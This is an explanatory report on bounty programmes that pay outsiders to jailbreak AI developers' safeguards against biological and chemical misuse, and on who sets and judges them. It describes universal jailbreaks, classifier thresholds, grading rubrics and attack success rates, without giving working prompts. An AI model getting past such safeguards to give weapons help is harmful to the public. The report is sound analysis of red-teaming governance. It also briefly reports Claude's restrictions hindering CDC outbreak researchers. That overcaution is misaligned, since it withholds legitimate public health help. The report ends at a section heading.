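# Who hosts and who judges bounties against AI developers' own safeguards

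## How a safeguard bounty works and who decides what

A safeguard bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for showing that they can defeat an AI model's protections. These protections keep the model from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. Two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, run the best-known programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a winning entry, and OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward to $50,000 in July. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid strangers to report flaws in their software. In most safeguard bounties, the company that sells the model also writes the rules, grades the entries and decides what the public learns about them.

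### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards slightly more narrowly, as technical interventions that developers make to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Developers can also monitor accounts and suspend customers whose requests form a worrying pattern.

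Many of the bounties in this report concern a safeguard called a classifier, a separate AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One checks the incoming request. The other scores the answer as the model produces it, a fragment of a word at a time, and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. The developer sets that threshold, and the choice is partly commercial because a stricter one stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as those from chemistry students.

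A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only on one question phrased one way. The bounties mostly pay for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a whole class of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues explain that this is because a novice attempting a complicated scientific process needs help at many separate steps, needs more specific information than a textbook would give, and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

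A technique's breadth matters because a novice who relies on it needs it to work at every step. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent steps, it will work at all ten about 35% of the time. At 60% per step, the figure drops below 1%. Real attackers can retry, combine techniques or look up a missing step elsewhere, so these numbers are illustrations, not estimates of risk.

Sources disagree, even within Anthropic, on how many requests a jailbreak must answer to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require success on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), restates that definition as "a majority" of the target queries. Answering six queries out of ten would meet the later definition but probably not the earlier one. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty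 program* gives no figure, saying only that a universal jailbreak would have to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of several developers' models by the non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

### How a bounty differs from hired testing

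Developers also hire people to attack their models, a practice known as red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities by "dedicated individuals or teams". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early proposal for bounties on AI safety, drew the line at who takes part: red teaming uses resources the organisation commands, while a bounty gives unaffiliated people a formal way to report what they have found. The trade keeps the two apart as well. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) lists bug bounties and AI red teaming as separate services of the company, which runs bounty programmes for other firms. (The vocabulary does blur. Anthropic's researchers call the people who enter their bounties "red teamers".)

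The most important difference between hired testing and a bounty here is how people get paid. A hired tester normally earns a fee whatever they find, and can describe a near miss in the final report. A bounty entrant earns money only if the entry meets the success criterion, the written rule for what an entry must achieve to win. That rule usually also determines what the sponsor can say about the safeguard afterwards.

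The rule tends to be easier to apply in ordinary software bounties. If someone finds a way to open another customer's files, the company can repeat the steps to confirm it. A successful jailbreak produces text, and the judge must decide whether that text is accurate and detailed enough to help a person do harm. This is a matter of degree, and judging it takes expertise in a dangerous subject. Brundage and colleagues warned early on that the analogy between software vulnerabilities and the failings of AI systems was imperfect. British officials have since named the AI version "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes", according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

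### Four parties and five decisions

The sponsor, usually the developer of the safeguard, pays for the bounty. Entrants are outsiders who attack the safeguard. The host runs the programme by enrolling entrants, receiving their reports and paying them. The judge decides whether an entry meets the success criterion.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. HackerOne hosts Anthropic's current programme, while Anthropic sponsors and judges it, and pays "based on our sole criteria and discretion" for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information. Outsiders can also judge. Professional Security reported that the AI Security Institute judged the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge.

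Five decisions determine how a bounty comes out:

1. what is in scope
2. who may enter, and with what access
3. the success criterion
4. the verdict on each entry
5. what becomes public

A bounty's scope specifies the model, the version of its safeguards and the subject of the forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered that model only in Codex Desktop, one of the company's applications, so a jailbreak that worked only elsewhere was out of scope. The version can matter even more. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave bounty hunters to attack refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, far too much for a product. When a bounty ends with no winning entry, which this report calls a null result, the result applies to the version that people attacked and provides little evidence about a more permissive version that customers later use.

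The sponsor also decides who can enter and what information they get. Anthropic and OpenAI both select entrants from applications and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A sponsor can also explain how the defence works, share the questions in advance, or tell entrants which of their answers fell short. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving entrants the test questions and grading rubrics improved the quality of submissions. Withholding them would make the contest harder without making the safeguard stronger. Real attackers get no feedback from the developer, though, and Sharma and colleagues argue that the feedback they gave entrants made their test more demanding for the safeguard than real conditions.

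To define success, someone must choose the questions, how many of them an entrant has to get answered, how far the prompt may change between them, and how good each answer has to be. Judging the answers requires an answer key, meaning the rubric and reference answers the judge uses to grade a model's output. Sharma and colleagues built theirs by putting each question to a model without safeguards and listing the key points in its answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer the entrant obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average score, which is a defensible pass mark, though several other fractions would be too.

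Even with a precise criterion, the judge must decide whether each answer is correct or merely contains the expected words, and whether a reworded prompt counts as the same technique. Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, so someone must also decide whether an entry is new. Entrants often can't check these verdicts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade against rubrics that researchers never see, and they want independent experts to hear appeals.

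A winning entry is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm, so hardly anyone wants complete transcripts posted online. But the agreements that entrants sign restrict much more than the transcripts. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that Anthropic selected them. They need the company's consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, though the company may publish the data they submit. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on the sponsor's account of how the contest went.

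### Nine answers out of ten

In a hypothetical bounty, a developer writes ten forbidden questions about a dangerous pathogen and offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. An entrant finds a technique that gets detailed answers to nine of them, but she has to change a few words of the prompt between questions because no single wording works on all nine. The classifier blocks everything she tries on the tenth question.

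Suppose the developer defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that gets detailed answers to at least eight of the ten questions, and lets entrants adapt the wording because a determined attacker would do so too. An entrant who gets nine detailed answers then wins the full $20,000. Her result would also exceed the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use, at least in the number of questions answered.

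Or suppose the developer reserves the full prize for ten answers and otherwise pays $1,000 for each question answered. She gets $9,000 for her nine answers. This is also reasonable, because the developer learns something worth paying for from a partial break, and the one missing answer might be the step that stops a novice. Sharma and colleagues likewise scaled their payouts by the number of questions answered.

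Now suppose the rule requires a single unchanged prompt to work on all ten questions. The invented entrant gets nothing, because she got only nine answers and reworded her prompt. This rule is also defensible, because a prompt that works exactly as written can spread online, and people with no skill can paste it in. The top prize in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had very similar terms. OpenAI offered a smaller prize to the first team to clear all ten questions with several prompts, and left awards for partial wins to its own discretion. With nine answers, the entrant would have missed both prizes and could have received only a discretionary award.

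| Success criterion | Her prize | What the developer can truthfully announce |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight of ten answers, wording may vary | $20,000 | An entrant found a universal jailbreak |
| Ten answers for the full prize, otherwise $1,000 each | $9,000 | Nobody won the full prize; one entrant earned a partial award |
| One unchanged prompt for all ten questions | Nothing | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |

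In every row, the safeguard stopped one question and let nine through. A customer or regulator who saw only the last announcement would have no way to know that.

Grading against the answer key can change the result just as much. Suppose five of her nine answers contain nearly everything in the key and the other four contain about 60% of it. All nine count if the pass mark is 50%, but only five count if it is 75%, which is too few to win the prize even under the most generous of the three rules. If the rubric is secret, she may never find out why she lost.

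Sponsors revise these rules from one campaign to the next. OpenAI went from ten questions for GPT-5 to five for GPT-5.5, and its later terms list no separate prize for using several prompts. Anthropic raised its maximum reward and cut what it paid for attacks that answered fewer questions. Cunningham and colleagues say it did this to encourage the search for universal attacks. Neither sponsor's changes look like an obvious attempt to protect a product, since five questions are presumably easier to clear than ten and a larger top prize attracts effort. In both cases, though, the sponsor changed what a given entry was worth.

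### Who checks the sponsor

So what stops a sponsor from making these decisions in its product's favour?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers are tempted to grade severity low. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attack, and admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. A motive to undergrade isn't proof that any developer has done it. Developers also have a motive to grade accurately, because a company that dismisses a real flaw will release a model with that flaw and may next hear of it from someone outside the bounty program.

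There are four views on who should judge a safeguard bounty. Some people think the developer should, because it knows its own system, already handles the dangerous material and has to make the repair. Others think a commercial platform is enough of a check, since a host that let sponsors cheat entrants would soon run short of entrants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold a third view, that outsiders must judge because nobody should grade a test of their own product. The fourth view is that no contest can certify a safeguard, whoever judges it, because a contest can prove that a hole exists but not that none is left. Brundage and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that bounties are not sufficient to ensure a system is safe.

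## The case for letting the developer set and judge the test

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their bounties mainly as a way to find and close holes in their safeguards. The company that has to make the repair is the natural judge for that purpose, because an outsider's opinion of an entry doesn't improve the safeguards until someone at the developer acts on it.

The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argued that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met its own standard. Anthropic lists the bounty there as one of several ways to learn that a jailbreak exists, along with automated monitoring and hired firms that watch forums and black markets. It expected its classifiers to fail sometimes, with an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak available on one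 day in every five to ten, or less often, and planned to fix each one as it appeared. On this view, the bounty is a payment for early warning, and a company can decide for itself which warnings are worth paying for.

### What a judge needs to know

To judge a jailbreak, you need a threat model, which is an account of who might attack and what help they would need. For its own threat model, Anthropic consulted the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and drew on a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The attacker it has in mind has basic scientific training, works on a weapon for weeks or months, and asks an AI model dozens of questions. This is why the company wants universal jailbreaks that leave the answers accurate. A judge who hadn't studied the problem might be more impressed by a single alarming paragraph, even though it wouldn't help a novice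 much.

Anthropic admits that it could be wrong about this. A novice might get a usable plan from the model in one short session and carry it out alone. The company has no confident view on how likely that is, and it left such cases out of its main analysis for now. An outside biologist who worried more about short sessions would write a different success criterion, perhaps one that paid well for a single very good answer. But she would have trouble arguing for it, because Anthropic has published only a summary of its threat model.

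The developer also has the easiest access to the right answers. Anthropic's researchers built their answer key from the output of a model without safeguards, and outsiders can do the same only if the company lends them one. Public tests are a poor replacement. Anthropic points out that two well-known sets of questions on dangerous biology, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, omit the questions closest to its threat model because publishing them would be hazardous. The classifiers it was about to release blocked 64.6% of the first set and 72.3% of the second, but 100% of the material from its own internal trial of attack planning. Someone with only the public questions would have thought the safeguard much leakier than it was on the questions that worry Anthropic most. (Then again, only Anthropic can vouch for the 100%, since it ran the trial.)

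A developer also hears from the people it blocks by mistake. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because drug developers and public health workers rely on the answers. A judge who sees only jailbreaks won't hear those complaints, and might demand a safeguard that nobody could use. But the complaints come from paying customers, so they also give the developer a commercial reason to judge borderline answers harmless.

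### Repair, and who bears the loss

Developers can make some repairs very quickly. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, trained a classifier on variations of the first half and tested it on the second. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and another hour or two to evaluate, although deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of hard biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. The developer is in the best position to decide whether a repair justifies the extra false alarms. In its account of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also promises to reproduce and fix reported jailbreaks quickly, then test again.

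To fix a flaw quickly, the developer has to hear about it at once, but it doesn't have to decide who wins the prize. Between May and August 2025, testers from Britain's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's prototypes and met its engineers roughly every week. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led it to change the product. OpenAI sorted the reports itself, so this wasn't outside judging, but the fixes didn't depend on anyone winning a contest.

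The remaining argument is that, of the parties who might judge a bounty, the developer would lose most from wrongly dismissing a flaw. A platform or hired expert would lose some reputation over a wrong verdict, but the developer would be the company whose model helped with an attack. I think this is a good argument that developers care whether their safeguards work, but a weaker one that they care enough. Most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on the victims, and no company could come close to paying for it. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on finding flaws, even if it judged every entry honestly.

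### The terms of seven rounds

Anthropic's rounds have moved from prototypes towards the live product. In August 2024 it let invited entrants attack a safeguard that it hadn't yet released. It did this again in May 2025 with newer classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and kept the round small so that it could answer submissions quickly (Anthropic, 2025). Entrants in the standing programme get free access to the company's most advanced model with the classifiers that customers face, so their results apply more directly to the product.

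OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. It offered the top prize for a single prompt that gets every question on a fixed list answered from a new chat. OpenAI kept this format for its next two models.

| Programme | Top prize | Scope | Access | Success criterion | Judge | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
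| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Unreleased safeguards; high-risk areas including weapons and cyber | By invitation | Answers to "a defined number" of harmful questions | Not stated | Not stated at launch |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | By invitation | "Verified" jailbreak that works consistently across many topics | Not stated | Not stated at launch |
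| Anthropic, standing programme (terms of March 2026) | $35,000 | Live classifiers on the latest model; biological | Rolling applications | Detailed answers to a shared question set, on a sliding scale | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved findings |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | ChatGPT agent; biological and chemical | Vetted invitations and applications | One prompt, ten questions, clean chat | Not stated; OpenAI decides partial awards | Non-disclosure agreement on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
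| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | GPT-5; biological and chemical | Vetted invitations and applications | The same, without setting off moderation | Not stated; OpenAI decides partial awards | The same |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop; biological | Vetted invitations and applications | One prompt, five questions, clean chat, no moderation | Not stated; OpenAI decides partial awards | The same |
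| OpenAI, standing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models; biological | Rolling applications | Universal jailbreak that defeats a "predefined" challenge | Not stated; OpenAI decides partial awards | Non-disclosure agreement |

None of the seven sets of terms names an outside judge.

A sponsor that wanted a null result could get one by paying too little to attract good attackers. Top prizes have gone up instead. In May 2025 Anthropic gave its bounty range as $1,500 to $26,000, with the top figure slightly above the ceiling in its public announcement. It estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour at the top rate, though someone who spends 50 hours and fails earns nothing. Anthropic also committed to looking for black markets in jailbreaks and to considering higher payments if jailbreaks were worth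 more there than its bounty. This is a sensible check, since the company doesn't control the black-market price.

OpenAI's maximum reward for an exceptional critical security flaw is now nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is more than three times its top prize for a biological jailbreak. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI takes jailbreaks less seriously, because the two kinds of flaw may differ in how hard they are to find and in who else would buy them.

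### Where the sponsor keeps its discretion

Most of Anthropic's discretion is in the grading. It shows entrants in the standing programme the questions but publishes no pass mark. The "sole criteria and discretion" clause lets the company place an entry anywhere on a sliding scale with no stated minimum. An entrant could get an answer to every question, receive a small award because those answers were too vague under the rubric, and have no grounds for appeal in the terms.

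One reasonable defence is that nobody can list in advance every way an answer might be useless, so a sponsor with no discretion would have to pay for text that matched the rubric but would fail in a laboratory. But this supports flexible grading more than it supports hiding the rubric from vetted entrants.

OpenAI's rule for the top prize leaves the judge less discretion, because anyone can check whether a single prompt produced all five answers. The judge must still decide whether each answer is good enough, and OpenAI hasn't announced a standard for that. It has published a threshold for a less dangerous subject. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for other safety problems in March, it told entrants that an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time.

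The discretion in OpenAI's terms matters most to people who nearly win. An entrant who clears four of the five questions might get a large award or nothing, and can't know which before spending weeks on the attempt. The moderation rule, which OpenAI added for GPT-5, is fair in principle, since a real attacker would also want to avoid attention. But an entrant could get five dangerous answers and still lose the prize for setting off a moderation alarm. Outsiders would need to know how quickly OpenAI acts on such alarms to judge whether the safeguard had worked.

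The confidentiality agreements make all of this hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic forbids entrants to reveal the questions, the jailbreaks, details of the classifiers or the identity of other participants. Two people who received different awards for similar work could not publicly compare their submissions without breaking the agreement.

### How much secrecy the danger justifies

The case for secrecy rests on information hazards. A successful entry contains accurate instructions for part of a weapon. The answer key gathers the important details in one place, and even the list of questions shows which steps experts consider difficult. Publishing a technique before the developer fixes the flaw would let anyone use it. These are good reasons to keep the material from the public, though not necessarily from every outside judge.

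Resolved jailbreaks are a harder case. A technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on a model with weaker protection. It may also suggest variations that the repair doesn't cover, and Anthropic uses language models to generate such variations when it trains new classifiers. But Anthropic says that effective universal jailbreaks are already public for most models without such classifiers. An attacker willing to use one of those models gains little from reading about a technique that Anthropic has fixed. Delaying publication and leaving out the working details would probably remove most of the danger.

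The hazard argument is a very weak reason to keep the outcome secret. Publishing the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the version they attacked and the number of questions the best entry cleared would not help anyone make a weapon. News of a win could alert attackers to an open hole, but the sponsor can fix the hole before announcing the win. Anthropic has released figures of this kind, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 in a public challenge in February 2025.

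OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the result of any of its biological rounds, though one could be mentioned in its long technical reports on later models. In March 2026 it mentioned the campaigns on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without saying whether anyone had won. In July it doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, but still gave no result. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract stronger attackers, or because somebody had won and it wanted more winning entries. The increase fits both explanations equally well.

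### Leaving jailbreaks out altogether

The sponsor's greatest power is setting the scope, because it can decline to pay for jailbreaks at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They found 168 policies, and the other 96 companies had no reporting channel. Only 48 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, three times as in scope and eight times as out of scope.

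Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if the worst result is a rude chatbot. It doesn't hold for weapons, where the user is the attacker and the harm falls on other people. Complete prevention may also be impossible for most security problems, but companies still pay for reports of them. For AI flaws more generally, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was just the model behaving as expected.

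These counts don't show that eight companies ignore dangerous jailbreaks, because the policies cover all sorts of misbehaviour and Piao and colleagues couldn't see the scope of ten private programmes. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but pays for biological ones in private campaigns. Still, the study is a reason to give Anthropic and OpenAI some credit. They wrote their own rules and chose to pay for an embarrassing kind of flaw, when most policies that mention such flaws exclude them.

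### Whether the public would find out

Defenders of self-judging argue that public attacks on models discourage developers from grading themselves too generously. Many people attack popular models without being offered a prize, and some of them post what they find. A company that boasts about an easy test will soon be embarrassed when an outsider breaks its product, so it has little to gain from cheating. Anthropic even accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media and public forums.

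Outsiders can embarrass a developer without contradicting anything it has said about its bounty. In July 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five turns of conversation. No model fully resisted, and success rates reached 88%, according to Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. But Cisco chose its own questions and its own standard for a dangerous answer. A developer can truthfully reply that nobody has shown a universal jailbreak by its definition, and if the pass mark is secret, nobody can prove otherwise. Cisco also embarrassed all the major developers at once, so a customer put off by the news had no obviously safer product to buy.

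Vague claims are even harder to refute, and a sponsor that publishes no result gives critics nothing to disprove. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own tests and its programme of internal and external testing. An outsider who jailbroke Astra wouldn't have refuted this, because GPT-5.6 Sol might be even easier to jailbreak.

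There are also some failures the public cannot find. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had disclosed this in its own risk report, where it also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The company deserves credit for the disclosure. Someone attacking the public product would presumably have found the classifiers switched on, so the public learned of the gap only when the company chose to report it.

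The reply fails most seriously when the first outsider to find a flaw intends to use it. That person has good reason to keep quiet, and the public may find out only after an attack. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists also looking for it. That is plausible if many capable people are looking and would report what they found. How many do so depends partly on the size of the prize, who gets in and whether entrants trust the judge, all of which the developer controls.

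## The case for hosting by a commercial bounty platform

Skilled attackers may stay away from a bounty if they expect the developer to cheat them. One remedy is to have a commercial platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, host the bounty. These platforms host bounties for other firms and bring them registered security researchers. Supporters argue that a platform needs researchers as much as it needs sponsors, so it has a reason to treat both fairly.

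### What a platform does

A platform first helps the sponsor decide whom to let in. According to HackerOne's *Platform Documentation*, a sponsor can invite particular researchers, require a minimum record of valid reports, or admit only people who have passed a background or identity check. These checks are useful in a biological bounty, where the sponsor doesn't want to give strangers a list of dangerous questions.

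Researchers then file their reports through the platform, and someone has to triage them, which means separating the real flaws from the mistakes and repeats. A sponsor can do this alone or buy the service from the platform. The software company GitLab buys it, and under its *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff validate reports before GitLab's security team takes them on. Under HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2016), the sponsor owes the bounty when a report meets the sponsor's requirements, and HackerOne handles the payment.

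A researcher who disagrees with the outcome can ask for mediation. Under *Hacker Mediation*, HackerOne emails the sponsor and asks it to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the case, decides how strongly to pursue it and talks to both sides. Researchers can complain that the sponsor broke a promise on the bounty's page, for example by paying less than the stated minimum, or by taking a system out of scope after somebody reported a flaw in it. They can also complain that a decision departs from broad industry standards.

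HackerOne's rules mention no power to overrule the sponsor. If HackerOne staff triaged a report, its mediators can have them correct it. Otherwise, the mediators give the sponsor "recommendations", according to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. Immunefi's *Mediation* calls that platform's recommendations non-binding, though it forbids sponsors from arbitrarily breaking their own terms. Intigriti lets the sponsor make the final decision on severity.

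If HackerOne still thinks the sponsor decided wrongly, it can pay the researcher itself. HackerOne's *Making Things Right* describes a fund for this and a committee that votes each week on who should benefit. This is a decent remedy for the researcher, but it doesn't change the verdict, so a sponsor could still announce that nobody had won.

The last service is legal protection. Anti-hacking laws are so broad that researchers might be sued even for good-faith testing, so platforms encourage sponsors to give a written promise not to sue, called a safe harbour. HackerOne (2026) introduced one for AI research in January. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it also commit to supporting researchers if a third party pursues claims over authorised research.

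The new safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. Sponsors don't have to adopt it, but once they do, under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* only HackerOne's staff can switch the protection off, and nobody may withdraw it retroactively. The safe harbour doesn't change the scope the sponsor set for the bounty.

### Who had the last word in the AI programmes

Anthropic used HackerOne as a host but kept the important decisions. According to HackerOne's announcement of the August 2024 round, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, HackerOne provides the private programme, while Anthropic takes applications on its own form, selects the entrants and sets the number of harmful questions that a universal jailbreak must answer. In the standing programme, a clause explicitly leaves decisions to Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion".

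The public challenge of February 2025 is a little less clear. It had 339 participants and offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them with several. The four winning teams shared $55,000, and HackerOne reports that one of them had a "borderline-universal" jailbreak. The advertised prizes totalled only $30,000 and neither was for a borderline case, so the departure from the rules favoured the entrants. HackerOne doesn't say who created the borderline category, but the money came from Anthropic.

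OpenAI has no obvious need for a platform for its biological bounties, because it vets applicants and decides on partial awards itself. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tight control of their security research programmes.

 That leaves mediation as the main way in which a platform might influence a verdict.

Mediation works best when the sponsor has made a clear promise. The invented entrant from the opening section got nine answers out of ten. If the sponsor had offered $20,000 for eight answers and then refused to pay, HackerOne could point to a broken promise. If the rule had required one unchanged prompt for all ten questions, she would have no case. Mediation can also do little when a sponsor reserves "sole criteria and discretion", because that sponsor has promised very little.

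An entrant in Anthropic's programme would also have trouble making her argument to HackerOne's mediators. HackerOne advises researchers to cite the bounty's rules and to mention similar reports that had different outcomes. She can't cite a rubric she has never seen, and the confidentiality agreement makes it hard to learn how other entries fared. The mediators have backgrounds in security analysis, which wouldn't help them decide whether a paragraph about a pathogen is accurate. Mediation is open only to researchers with a positive score for past reports, so a biologist entering her first bounty might not qualify.

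### What the platform adds

Even a host that can't overrule anyone makes some kinds of cheating harder. A sponsor that uses HackerOne starts from standard guidelines on severity, scope and response times, and a researcher who has entered other bounties will notice if the terms are unusual. A developer that hosts its own bounty can write all of these terms from scratch.

The platform also keeps a record of each report. HackerOne numbers reports and treats them as open or closed, so a rejected report stays on file with a company the sponsor doesn't control, and the sponsor would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned it. The record could also help with disputes about novelty, since Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks. If Anthropic rejected an entry as a repeat of an earlier one, HackerOne could compare the two reports, but it would have nothing to compare if Anthropic said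 its own staff had found the technique first. The record is also private, so it protects the public only if someone who can read it is free to speak about it.

The platform's last resort is to drop the sponsor, as HackerOne did in 2020 with Voatz, which sold a smartphone voting app. MIT researchers had reported flaws that they said could let an attacker alter, stop or expose a vote. Voatz rejected the findings and accused the researchers of bad faith, but Trail of Bits, a security firm Voatz had hired, largely confirmed the flaws. Voatz also changed its bounty policy to say that it couldn't "guarantee safe harbor" to researchers who accessed its live election systems.

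HackerOne then ended the programme, citing Voatz's "pattern of interactions with the research community". Voatz was the first organisation HackerOne had expelled in its eight years, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz*. Voatz blamed a small group of researchers who believed it had reported one of them to the FBI, and denied having done so. HackerOne told SearchSecurity that the programme had helped Voatz find and fix vulnerabilities but had not met HackerOne's "partnership standards".

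The Voatz case shows that a platform will sometimes give up a customer to keep researchers' trust. It gives less reason to expect a platform to correct a customer's wrong verdict. Jack Cable, a Stanford student, reported a flaw to Voatz through HackerOne, and Voatz told him it wasn't critical. Trail of Bits later rated it critical, though Voatz replied that the feature wasn't in use in any government election. The correction came from a hired auditor with access to the system, and HackerOne dropped Voatz only after a public fight over how the company treated researchers.

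HackerOne also gave up little business by expelling Voatz. Voatz said it had paid nearly $6,000 in bounties through HackerOne and other channels, while Anthropic paid more than nine times as much for one week's challenge. Voatz kept control over its own testing after the expulsion and promptly announced that it would launch a new bounty. An AI developer could do the same, and researchers would then lose the platform's protection.

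Intigriti has a more predictable penalty, which is that it may suspend a sponsor that loses more than five mediations in a year. That limit could restrain a large software company that receives hundreds of reports. But the February 2025 challenge produced only four winning teams, so a sponsor could wrongly reject every good entry in a contest of that size and stay under the limit.

### The sponsor is the customer

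HackerOne told the Senate Commerce Committee in written answers that the sponsor of a bounty is "its customer" and always determines whether a hacker's conduct is authorised. The main objection to relying on a platform is that its customer is the sponsor, which pays it and can take its business elsewhere, rather than the researchers who do the work.

*Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, a 2022 report by Kenway, François and colleagues, examines whether bounties could help expose harm from AI systems. The report, written for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against such harm, concludes that the platforms' business models tend to bias their decisions towards the interests of the organisations being tested. For example, platforms typically give the sponsor a right to keep reports secret, so a researcher may be unable to publish a flaw even after the company has dealt with it.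 The report therefore recommends that bounties guarantee "some form of public disclosure", as Smith (2022) notes in her summary, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*.

In a later survey, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found five programmes that paid outsiders to find bias in AI systems. They credit platforms with expertise, oversight and help in settling conflicts, but warn that platforms may suppress findings because they depend on sponsors for business. They take this warning from Kenway and colleagues, so the two works aren't independent evidence for it. Neither gives a figure for how often platforms side with sponsors.

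The survey includes a useful comparison of two bounties hosted on HackerOne. In 2021 Twitter ran one for bias in the tool that cropped its users' images. It gave entrants the scoring rubric in advance and let them publish their findings on a set timetable without asking permission. Anthropic imposed a confidentiality agreement that covers even jailbreaks it has fixed. Since the host was the same, the difference in openness came from the sponsors. Openness was easier for Twitter, though, because flaws in an image-cropping tool can't help anyone build a weapon, and Twitter had already partly retired the tool.

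Bugcrowd's service for finding bias in AI models leaves the sponsor in a similar position. The sponsor determines the scope, severity scoring and reward structure "with guidance from Bugcrowd". According to Kucenko and colleagues, Bugcrowd then validates and ranks the findings. It therefore does more judging than HackerOne appears to do for Anthropic, although it uses a scale that the sponsor has approved.

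Platforms can reasonably reply that a sponsor benefits from treating researchers well. HackerOne tells its customers that the best researchers often choose programmes by reputation, and that fair treatment keeps them coming back. This is probably true of ordinary software, where a researcher who dislikes one company's bounty can choose from hundreds of others. The argument is weaker for AI safeguards, because very few companies offer large prizes for biological jailbreaks, and someone who has spent months learning how Anthropic's classifiers behave can't easily sell that knowledge to a different sponsor.

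### What Gujarat's factories did with auditors they paid

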